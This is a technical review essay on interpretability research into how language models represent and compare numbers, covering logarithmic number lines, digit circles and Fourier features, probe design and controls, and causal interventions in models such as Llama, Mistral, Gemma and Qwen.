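### A conflict that mostly isn't one

Cacioli's paper on Weber's law, posted in March 2026, presents the logarithmic result as contradicting Zhu and colleagues. According to Cacioli, they found that evenly spaced targets suited their probes better than logarithmic ones. In fact Zhu and colleagues used only logarithmic targets, so their results don't conflict with logarithmic spacing. (A later probing study of Mistral-7B, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), also used a logarithmic target.)

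The probes of Zhu and colleagues already had a logarithmic target, so logarithmic spacing can't explain their imprecision. AlquBoj and colleagues mistakenly suggest that the probes were imprecise because the models space numbers non-linearly.

### Distances between 26 numbers

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can reliably notice is proportional to the size of what they are judging. A logarithmic scale produces this pattern if the noise is the same everywhere on it. Cacioli tested whether language models have such a scale, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity". The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

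Cacioli averaged each number's activations over five sentences, measured the distance between the averages for each of the 325 pairs of numbers, and ranked the pairs by distance. This method doesn't depend on choosing one direction. If the number line is even, the ranking should follow |*a* − *b*|, and if it is logarithmic, the ranking should follow |log *a* − log *b*|. In the layers of Llama where the pattern was clearest, the rank correlation was .93 to .96 for the logarithmic prediction and .51 to .69 for the even one. The logarithmic prediction also fit better in all 16 later layers of both models, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

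This is much stronger evidence against even spacing than β is, at least across three orders of magnitude. It is weaker evidence that the spacing is specifically logarithmic. Cacioli notes that other smooth compressions would produce similar correlations, and that the comparison left out piecewise-linear scales. One such scale, the floating-point scheme that Zhu and colleagues mentioned, would give broadly similar distances for these 26 numbers.

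Cacioli also tried to steer the models' judgements along the direction found by a probe trained to predict the logarithm. The prompts asked which of two expressions was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". The version planned in advance used numerals, but the models were already too accurate on those for steering to make much difference. The table compares the average change in the probability of an answer when steering along the probe's direction with the change from random directions.

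| Model and layer | Change in probability | Relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest geometry) | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.2 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest geometry) | 0.001 | 2.3 times |

Cacioli concludes that models use the magnitude direction in early layers, but not in the later layers where the logarithmic pattern is strongest. The evidence for this is weak. The paper's table and text give different values for the effect at Llama's layer 23, and the larger value is 40% of the early effect. In Mistral, the late effect is tiny but nearly as specific as the early one. The probe also fitted 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers, so it fitted perfectly in every layer and its direction was not uniquely determined. Cacioli found that the first principal component also followed the logarithm,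 which makes the direction plausible, but a late layer could still use magnitude along other directions.

The behavioural results are another reason not to infer from the geometry of a model's number representations that the model uses that geometry. Llama's accuracy on these comparisons rose from 75% when one number was 5% larger than the other to 89% when it was three times as large, as Weber's law predicts. Mistral had the same logarithmic geometry, but the absolute difference between the numbers predicted its accuracy better than their ratio did.

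### Round numbers hide the last digit

Cacioli also concludes that digit structure is real but "subordinate" to magnitude. In a joint analysis, log-magnitude uniquely explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, and digit structure 8% to 15%. But the analysis measured digit structure only by how many digits a number has, so it doesn't test Levy and Geva's base-10 account, which concerns the digits' values.

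The choice of numbers adds to the problem. The set was 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and then 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Sixteen of these 26 numbers end in 0, including every number above 10 except 15. Those 16 have the same position on a circle for the units digit and on Fourier features of periods 2, 5 and 10, so these circles add nothing to the distance between the numbers in 120 of the 325 pairs. Detecting a units circle requires numbers such as 42, 47 and 52, because the circle brings 42 and 52 together even though 47 is closer to both in value. Round numbers are also a concern because the ALBERT study found them closer to the middle of the embedding space than their neighbours.

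Cacioli planned to test for periodic patterns only if the smooth models fitted poorly. They fitted well, so Cacioli did not run the test. But the models were fitted to distances between mostly round numbers, so their good fit is little evidence that periodic patterns are absent.

A second paper, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), shows how much the conclusion depends on the numbers tested. It examined two shorter ranges in six models. For every whole number from 4 to 20, the logarithm alone reached rank correlations of .60 to .93, depending on the model. For 13 numbers from 70 to 130, it reached only .14 to .44. Adding a fixed extra distance between two-digit and three-digit numbers raised this to .32 to .68. A similar adjustment at 150, where the number of digits stays the same, made almost no difference.

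Log-magnitude is bound to dominate over a range from 1 to 1,000 because it varies so much, but between 70 and 130 it varies little, and the number of digits matters at least as much. Llama 3 showed a large jump at 100 even though its tokenizer gives 99 and 100 one token each, so the effect does not depend on the number of tokens. Much of the structure between 70 and 130 remains unexplained even with the adjustment, and digit circles or Fourier features could account for some of it.

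A magnitude line can also coexist with other features. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that for the numbers 1 to 9 in Qwen2.5-Math, the direction separating odd from even numbers was almost perpendicular (88.8°) to the magnitude direction. This is limited evidence that the model stores parity as a feature, because the test sentences named the category ("The set of odd numbers includes three"), so the direction may partly reflect those words.

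### Why a model might compress large numbers

Cacioli's explanation is that small numbers are more common in text. Efficient coding, a theory neuroscientists developed for the senses, holds that a system with limited capacity should devote more of its range to common inputs. In the simplest version, the step from each number to the next is proportional to its frequency. If the frequency of *n* is proportional to 1/*n*, the steps add up to a logarithm.

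Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency fell as *n*^−0.77, so a number ten times as large appeared about a sixth as often. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/*n*. Under the simplest version of the theory, however, a decline of *n*^−0.77 would place numbers at positions proportional to *n*^0.23, which corresponds to a β of about 1.7. All six models that AlquBoj and colleagues tested had a smaller β on the first principal component, so if frequency is the cause, something else must add to the compression.

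Decimal notation is one possible cause of the compression. Each step from 10 to 100 to 1,000 adds one digit, so a model that tracks the number of digits will compress large numbers regardless of how often they appear in text. To separate this effect from that of frequency, researchers would have to train models on text with altered number frequencies, which Cacioli did not do.

Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, who include two members of the AlquBoj group, compared existing models instead in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*. They counted the whole numbers up to 10,000 in four training corpora and measured β in nine models trained on them. β tended to be larger where large numbers were more common, and models with a larger β were better at comparing numbers. This fits the frequency explanation, but four corpora provide at most four independent frequency patterns,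 and the corpora differ in other ways too.

The analogy with brains also has limits. In animals, the noise in a representation of magnitude grows with the magnitude. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed the activations for the same 26 numbers and measured how much each number's position varied between the five sentences. Along the main magnitude direction, this variation fell slightly as numbers grew, roughly as *n*^−0.19. Numbers that are more frequent in text tended to vary more (correlation .84), perhaps because they occur in more varied contexts.

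This doesn't contradict Weber's law as a description of errors. On a logarithmic line, even with this slight decline, a number ten times as large would have an error about 6.5 times as large. The measurement also doesn't capture random noise, since the same sentence always produces the same activation.

### Numbers as strings

The digits 911 can stand for a quantity or a telephone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, examined how models combine the two readings. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, which took a million questions per model.

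They compared the ratings with two measures. The first is numerical and uses the difference between the logarithms:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

Apart from a small correction for zero, the corresponding similarity is the smaller number divided by the larger. The second measure is the edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one string into the other. The numbers 399 and 400 are almost identical by the first measure but differ in all three characters. The numbers 375 and 975 differ in one character, although the larger is 2.6 times the smaller.

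The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each measure explained, averaged over the six models. In one condition, the prompt marked each number as an integer, int(375), and in another, as a string, str(375).

| Prompt | Numerical | Edit distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Integer | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| String | 41% | 31% | 62% |

When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the logarithmic measure with the plain difference |*x* − *y*|, the share explained by the numerical measure and edit distance together fell from 73% to 57%. So the ratings also fit compressed spacing better than even spacing. The markers changed how much each reading contributed, but both remained, and an unfamiliar number base had a larger effect. In base 4, the numerical measure's share for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 78% to 34%, while the edit distance's share rose from 11% to 37%.

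A model that stores each digit separately could produce this string similarity, because numbers with the same digits in the same places would share part of their representation. But the results don't show that the digits lie on circles, because edit distance treats a change from 3 to 4 the same as a change from 3 to 8.

Marjieh and colleagues found a similar mixture inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one linear probe to predict the numerical distance between the two numbers in the question and another to predict the edit distance, using the activation just before the model gave its rating. The first probe's output had a correlation of .92 with the numerical distance and .39 with the edit distance. The second probe's output had a correlation of .65 with the edit distance and .53 with the numerical distance. Both probes measure a relation between two numbers that the model was about to rate,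 so they don't show how it stores either number on its own.

In a more practical test, the models had to choose which of two test tubes was closer to a target concentration, such as 685 or 791 parts per million for a target of 785. Llama 3.1 8B picked the wrong tube, the one with more matching digits, in 37% of three-digit cases and 47% of five-digit cases. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the 47% figure may reflect guessing more than a preference for similar strings. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong in 11% of three-digit cases and GPT-4o in 0.02%. However, edit distance explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's similarity ratings and only 11% in Llama 3.1 70B's, so a model whose ratings depend heavily on shared digits can still choose the closer number when the other option shares more digits with the target.

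## What accurate probes do and do not show, 2025 to 2026

The probes of Zhu and colleagues were too imprecise to recover exact numbers. In June 2025, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues argued in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that the shape of the probe caused this imprecision. They studied the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, all of which have one token for each number from 0 to 999.

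They compared four probes. Two were regressions, one fitted to the value and one to its logarithm, with the output rounded to a whole number. The other two were classifiers that score every number *i* from 0 to 999 and pick the highest:

score(*i*) = (**W**_out **s**ᵢ) · (**W**_in **x**)

Here **x** is the embedding, **W**_in reduces it to 100 coordinates, and **s**ᵢ is a fixed description of the number *i*. The sinusoidal probe describes *i* by its sines and cosines at many frequencies, and the binary probe describes it by its binary digits. **W**_out translates the description into the same 100 coordinates. An ordinary classifier learns a separate vector for each number, so it has no vector for a number missing from its training data. The sinusoidal probe can compute a vector for a missing number, such as 375, from that number's sines and cosines.

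Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probes only on numbers held out of training, a twentieth at a time. The sinusoidal probe did best and was nearly perfect on almost every model. On Llama 3 1B, its only errors were on 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they replaced the embeddings with random vectors, or shuffled which embedding belonged to which number, accuracy fell to 0. The embeddings therefore follow a pattern that carries over from some numbers to others. But the controls don't show that this pattern consists of circles, because enough waves added together can approximate many other patterns, including a line.

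OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little wave-like regularity, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them, yet the model is excellent at arithmetic. The table shows each model's error rates on sums of numbers below 500 and subtractions of numbers below 1,000, and the share of errors that involve a number the probe misread.

| Model | Addition errors | Involving a misread number | Subtraction errors | Involving a misread number |
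|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | – | 0.37% | – |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

Kadlčík and colleagues conclude that imprecise embeddings cause some of the errors. The share of errors that involve a misread number means little unless we also know the share of all questions that do. For Llama 3 1B, we can work this out from the four numbers above. In addition, only the number 4 can occur. It appears in 0.4% of the questions and is about eleven times as common among the errors. In subtraction, three of the four numbers can occur, and they appear in 0.6% of the questions but only 0.39% of the errors, so the link is present in addition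 but not in subtraction.

An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers until the probe read them correctly. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications.

### From embeddings to later layers

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, October 2025), by much of the same group, extended the work to later layers. It introduced a stricter probe that assigns one wave to each of its features and learns the wave's frequency, phase and amplitude. The researchers trained the probe on numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical codes, and tested it on numbers it had not seen. Across six models, its accuracy was above 90% in most layers, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers.

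A probe trained on all but one of the middle layers was also nearly perfect on the layer left out, so the format changes little from layer to layer. The type of text mattered more. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on templated sums, but those trained on templated sums did poorly on ordinary text. Most experiments on number representations use templates, so their probes may work in a narrower range of cases than the papers' titles suggest.

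For numbers longer than three digits, Štefánik and colleagues tried to use a probe to recover the earlier tokens from the last one. The probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero five tokens back. They left out models above 30 billion parameters, so it remains unexplained why OLMo 2 32B is an exception.

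### Correct answers behind wrong ones

Probes can also read the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studied three-digit addition in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, and all but one of those answers had the wrong hundreds digit. Sun and colleagues selected 800 sums, with wrong answers heavily over-represented, and trained probes on the activation at the equals sign. One set of probes predicted the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct one.

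In the last few layers, circular probes identified the digits of the model's own answer with about 92% accuracy, and those of the correct answer almost as accurately. When the two readings disagree, the model has probably made a mistake. Error detectors that compared the two readings, or were trained directly to recognise mistakes, mostly reached over 90% accuracy on a balanced test set.

Mistakes are much rarer in normal use. If a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, it would flag about 99 incorrect answers and 495 correct ones in 10,000 ordinary sums. Detectors trained on plain sums reached about 85% accuracy on word problems whose steps the model wrote as equations, but the best one reached only 72% when the model reasoned in free text. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the mistakes.

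A probe trained on correct answers might learn to do the addition itself. Sun and colleagues therefore checked layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have found the sum there too, but they could read it only in much later layers. This makes it unlikely that the probes did the whole addition. They may still have completed a calculation that the model had partly done, which is the interpretation Sun and colleagues favour.

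Štefánik and colleagues report a more extreme case. Llama 3.2 3B got only 5.9% of their division questions right, but in 94.4% of the wrong cases a probe in at least one layer read the correct result. Counting a success in any layer is generous, and the probes had again trained on correct results. In a cruder but more convincing experiment, the researchers deleted one of three layers that seemed to introduce errors, and the number of wrong divisions fell by 27% to 64%, depending on the layer. The shortened model wrote the corrected answers without a probe, so most of the calculation must have been in the model.

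### Has the probe learned the task?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a general check on what a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, using 45 categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category, which a probe can learn only by memorising which category goes with which word. They call the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity.

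| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network can learn almost any labelling, so its success is the weakest evidence about ELMo.

Linear probes can have the same problem when there are few examples. Cacioli, for example, fitted a probe to 26 numbers. Its perfect fit is not evidence of a number line, because 26 equations with 4,096 unknowns have an exact solution for practically any targets.

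High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so the task measures only a probe's ability to memorise. A probe that had learned to add would fail a control task with random answers, because addition would not help predict them. It would then look highly selective even though it was computing the sums itself. The layer-5 test by Sun and colleagues addresses this possibility more directly.

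Researchers can also design a control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's reasoning states would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position is a possible shortcut. One control therefore gave every state at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. For numbers, the obvious shortcut is length, which Zhu and colleagues controlled for.

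### A probe can impose its own shape

A circular probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent numbers on a circle. For example, a model might store each of the ten digits along its own unrelated direction. The probe can then take two weighted sums over these directions, weighting the direction for digit *t* by cos(2π*t*/10) in one and sin(2π*t*/10) in the other, which places the ten digits on a circle. Testing the probe on unseen numbers doesn't rule this out, because those numbers contain the same ten digits.

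The results from Gemma fit this alternative. Sun and colleagues take the success of circular probes as support for a circular code, but logistic probes, which learn a separate direction for each digit, did just as well. Retraining the circular probe with the digits in a scrambled order, such as 0, 4, 7, 1 and so on, could distinguish the two codes. The scrambled probe would work equally well if the digits had ten unrelated directions, but it would fail for most orders if they lay on a single circle, because a linear map can stretch or rotate a circle but can't rearrange the points on it.

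The plain linear probe failed in every layer of Gemma. When Sun and colleagues applied it to free text, it was right only 3% to 5% of the time, worse than blind guessing. The probe may just have been badly calibrated, so its failure may not be evidence against a number line.

Linear probes have the opposite problem, since they can find a line in a set of waves. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear probe can recover a position from embeddings made up entirely of sines and cosines. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the fit. By the paper's formula, ten sine waves account for 94% of the variation in position. The paper also confirms the effect with historical years in word embeddings. A linear probe can therefore predict a number's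 value with a high *R*² even if the model has no separate number line.

The choice of tool can also hide information. Štefánik and colleagues tried to read the earlier tokens of long numbers with TunedLens, a general method for translating activations into predicted tokens. It reached only about 50% accuracy and could not recover any token more than two positions back, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that the model had lost most of the number.

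### Peaks without readable digits

Many claims about circles rest on peaks in a Fourier analysis of number embeddings. Fu and colleagues tested how strong this evidence is and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language-trained system they examined, including GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 and GloVe word vectors. The same peaks appeared even in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, presumably because people prefer round numbers.

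For a controlled comparison, they trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. They then trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by *T* from its embedding. For *T* = 10, this is the last digit. They report the results as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

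The transformer reached a κ of 85 for the last digit, equivalent to 86.5% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of recurrent network, reached 78. An LSTM, an older kind, stayed at chance, although its embeddings had more period-10 power than the transformer's.

A theorem by Fu and colleagues explains how this can happen. Let Φ_T be the total power at period *T* and its fractions *T*/2, *T*/3 and so on, and let *N* be the number of embeddings. If we group the numbers by remainder and average the embeddings in each group, then Φ_T/*N* is the mean squared distance of these averages from the overall average. The power therefore measures how far apart the groups' centres are, but not how widely the numbers in each group are scattered. The theorem has two parts:

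- If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can predict the remainder better than chance.
- However large Φ_T is, there are embeddings with at least that much power from which no linear classifier can predict the remainder noticeably better than chance.

A linear classifier can do better than chance even when two groups have the same average. For example, if one group sits entirely at 0 and an equally large group is split evenly between −1 and 1, a cut at 0.5 classifies three-quarters of the points correctly. Fu and colleagues used logistic regression, which does no better than chance in this case because its best fit ignores the embedding when the groups have equal averages and equal sizes.

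Their proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single coordinate. For the numbers 0 to 99, it amounts to

*e*(*n*) = *A* · units + *B* · tens

| *A*, *B* | *e*(7), *e*(16), *e*(17) | Φ₁₀ | Best linear accuracy on the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 7, 6, 7 | 825 | 100% |
| 1, 1 | 7, 7, 8 | 825 | 19% |
| 1, 10 | 7, 16, 17 | 825 | 19% |

With *B* = 0, the embedding is the last digit. With *B* = 1, it is the sum of the digits, so 7, 16, 25 and all other numbers whose digits sum to 7 have the same embedding. A probe can give only one answer for each of the 19 possible sums, so it gets at most 19 of the 100 numbers right. The period-10 power is the same in both cases, because each group of numbers with the same last digit contains the same ten tens digits, which shift every group's average equally.

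With *B* = 10, the embedding is the number itself, so an evenly spaced number line has just as much period-10 power. It has no visible peak, however, because neighbouring frequencies have similar power. With *B* = 1, the digit-sum case, the main period-10 frequency has about 100 times the power of its neighbours, so this case is the better warning for anyone looking at a Fourier plot. If we extend it to 0 to 999 and let the tens run up to 99, the peak remains but the best accuracy falls to 10.9%.

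In the LSTM, the ten groups were far apart, but the points within each group were scattered even more widely along the same directions. The best ratio of separation to scatter was about a hundredth of the transformer's. This result applies only to linear probes on the input embeddings, so a later layer might still be able to compute the last digit.

Probes scored much higher in the same tests on large pretrained models. For the last digit, κ was above 99 in all eight models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, κ was 99.8 for the remainder after division by 3 but about −10 for division by 7, so the probes could not learn just anything. As with Levy and Geva's base-5 result, separate decimal digits alone could not explain the high κ for division by 3, but a Fourier feature of period 3 could.

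### Where readable digits come from

Fu and colleagues tested what makes the last digit readable by altering their transformer's training text in several ways. The Fourier peaks remained in every version.

| Change to the training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
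| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce peaks, but the model needs context to separate the digits. It learns from both the words around a number and other numbers nearby, and either source alone gives a weaker result.

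Architecture and training method also affect κ. Adding residual connections like a transformer's to the LSTM raised κ for the last digit from chance to 39. Switching the optimizer, which updates the weights, from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's κ from 72.1 to 85.4 but lowered κ for Mamba-2, another recurrent model, from 80.1 to 76.7.

Models trained only on addition can acquire readable digits in a different way. When numbers are split into three-digit tokens, 123,456 + 200,789 requires the model to compute 456 + 789 = 1,245, write 245 and carry the 1. The last token of the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,000, which favours periods that divide 1,000. Models trained on sums of up to nine digits developed almost perfectly readable last digits with both optimizers. When every number and answer fit into one token, the model never had to take a remainder, and κ stayed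 near chance. One of those models still learned to add pairs it had not seen, so a model can add without a linearly readable last digit in its embeddings.

The number base also affects which periods models learn. In base 15, models learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 they learned none. Fu and colleagues suggest that models learn remainders only if the base splits into factors with no common divisor, as 10 splits into 2 and 5. They tested only three bases, so this is still a conjecture.

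Karkada and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how text alone can produce circles. Word embeddings such as word2vec largely summarise which words occur near each other. Suppose how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. Then the main directions of variation in their embeddings are sines and cosines, and the largest pair forms a circle. For a sequence with two ends, such as years, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve. The half circles that Levy and Geva saw in Llama's representations of numbers look much like this curve.

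The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the order. A circle can therefore appear in a system that never does calendar arithmetic. But the theory doesn't explain the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, because it predicts that waves weaken steadily as their period gets shorter. Those peaks require something specific to decimal numbers, such as similar contexts for numbers with the same last digit.

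### From a readable number to a used one

Probes can read a property from a model's activations even if the model never had any reason to represent it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how Ravichander and colleagues trained models on examples that all had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Elazar and colleagues removed easily readable properties, such as parts of speech, from a language model's activations and found that its predictions did not necessarily get much worse. But in another study Belinkov cites, changing activations along a probe's gradient improved a model's grammar. Belinkov advises researchers to intervene on activations when they want to know whether a model uses a property.

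The table lists what common results about numbers support, assuming a test on unseen numbers, and which test should come next.

| Result | What it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe predicts the value | Weighted sums can recover the value | Fit waves without a line; shift the value and predict the new answer |
| A circular probe reads a digit | The digit is linearly readable | Scramble the order of the digits; turn the circle by 36° and check that only this digit changes, by 1 |
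| The embeddings have a period-10 peak | Average embeddings differ between last digits | Probe for the last digit |
| A probe reads the right answer behind a wrong one | The activations contain information about the answer | Probe layers that hold only the question's numbers; try to make the model write the answer |

Each intervention should keep the activation close to its normal size, and an equally large change in another direction should not have the same effect.

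When a model was about to give a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues moved its activation towards a vector that their probe read as the correct number. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, so later layers can use at least some of what the probe detects. But they chose the best strength for this shift separately for each layer and operation. They also replaced the number as a whole, so the experiment does not show whether the model used a line, circles or some other part of the pattern.

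## How models compare two numbers, 2023 to September 2026

Most of the causal experiments so far involved addition. Comparison is a fairer test of the number-line account, because picking the larger of two numbers requires only their order. A model that stores 61 and 12 as positions on a line can subtract one position from the other and check the sign, and moderate noise affects the answer only when the numbers are close. Circles suit addition but not comparison, because the angle between two digits doesn't show which is larger. On a digit circle, going from 2 to 7 takes half a turn, and so does going from 7 to 2.

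Psychologists inferred that people have a mental number line largely from how they compare numbers. People pick the larger number faster for 1 and 9 than for 1 and 2, and faster for 1 and 2 than for 8 and 9, as they would if they stored numbers on a compressed line. Hu and colleagues looked for the same effects with the numbers 1 to 9 in four models, using the similarity between activations in place of reaction time. In BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, similarity closely followed the distance between two numbers. The effect of size was less regular. Qwen2.5-Math showed it in sentences like "A number bigger than two is three" but not in the matching sentences about smaller numbers. These results describe only the geometry of the activations, since the models never had to choose a number. In Levy and Geva's experiment, Llama 3 8B had to choose, and its errors did not follow the distance between the numbers.

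### Early circuits and subspaces

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model put most of its probability on endings above 32. On average, the total probability of valid endings exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points. A few attention heads copied the start year to the last token, and the MLPs of the last four layers did most of the remaining computation. In the MLP that Hanna and colleagues examined most closely, the ten most important neurons together roughly computed "greater than", though no single neuron did.

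The activations entering these MLPs lay along a curve in order of year, like a number line. When Hanna and colleagues removed the directions that contained this curve, the model did almost as well as before. They then deleted all the information about the year that a linear probe could read from the attention heads' output, and the score fell only to 64.7%. They concluded that the ordered structure may not fully explain the behaviour. But a model that ignored the start year and always answered 99 would score 100%, so the 64.7% doesn't show how much information about the year the model still had.

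GPT-2's circuit was not a general method for comparing numbers. When a sentence gave the year a war ended and asked when it started, the model still favoured later years.

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, ran a more successful causal test, using remembered facts instead of written numbers. They asked Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and fitted a regression with five directions to the activations at the names. It predicted birth years, death years and latitudes with an *R*² above 0.8. They then pushed the activation at the second name along the regression's first direction. In roughly the first half of the layers, this changed the yes-or-no answer more often than a push in a random direction. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for birth years. For latitudes the advantage was small, but Llama's answers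 to those questions were already close to chance.

This test counts any changed answer as a success. An intervention that makes Messi's birth year later should only change "no" to "yes", but El-Shangiti and colleagues did not score which way the answers changed. This omission matters because Heinzerling and Inui had found that steering with the best single predictor of birth years changed the years erratically. The experiment shows that the direction influences comparisons, but not that the model compares two positions along it.

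### Readable comparisons, wrong answers

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained a linear probe to predict each number's logarithm, and a linear classifier on the last token of the question to predict which number was larger.

Comparing the two predicted logarithms worked well for numbers that were far apart. Accuracy declined when the numbers differed by less than a factor of 2 and was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time in most of the higher layers, but the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time when they had to answer after seeing one worked example. Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number. When both numbers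 were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

A linear classifier could do the comparison itself, because the difference between two logarithms is a weighted sum. To test this, Yuchi and colleagues trained another probe to predict that difference from the same token. In three of the models, the classifier did about as well as this probe, so it may just have subtracted two noisy values. In the other four, it did much better than the probe on close pairs, so those models probably do compare the numbers, and more precisely than a linear reading of their logarithms would allow.

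The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the models compare positions on a line. The models also don't necessarily represent both notations along the same line. A probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation (*R*² of 0.56), and a probe trained on scientific notation did even worse on decimals (0.34), although a single probe trained on both worked on both.

It is less clear why the models don't use the comparison in their answers. Probes can read it well only in later layers, which may be too late to affect the answer. Models whose probes did better in the first three layers also gave better answers. Fine-tuning the models on such questions raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and also rewarding them for making the comparison readable raised it to 94.8%. But training changes the whole model, and Yuchi and colleagues did not directly alter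 the representation while a model was answering.

### Comparing 12 and 61 in Qwen

Hindupur and colleagues did make such changes, in September 2026, and worked out the most detailed account so far of how a language model compares numbers. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is", after one example. The model was right for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. According to their account, it handles 12 and 61 as follows:

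1. By layer 13, the activation at the last digit of 12 holds the number's size as a position along one direction, **u**. The activation at the last digit of 61 holds that number's size along another direction, **v**₂.
2. In layer 14, one attention head looks back from 61 to 12 and copies the position of 12, writing it along a third direction, **v**₁. The activation at 61 now contains **v**₁*f*₁(12) + **v**₂*f*₂(61), a point on a plane, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ convert numbers into positions.
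3. Neurons in layer 14's MLP respond to parts of this plane. Some compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others detect which range the numbers are in.
4. Neurons in layer 15's MLP combine these local results into one answer for all two-digit numbers. They write it along a single direction, which now indicates that the second number is larger.
5. Later layers use this to find the winning number in the question, and the model writes 61.

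The positions don't have to be evenly spaced, and Hindupur and colleagues summarise them with a logarithmic curve. The numbers also form a curve in the wider activation space, but the model mostly doesn't need that second curve to compare two numbers.

To test step 1, they ran the model on 99 and 61, then copied only the position of 99 along **u** into the run on 12 and 61. The model answered 12 rather than 99 because the patch changes which number it picks, but not the digits it copies from the question. A successful patch therefore makes the model name the smaller number.

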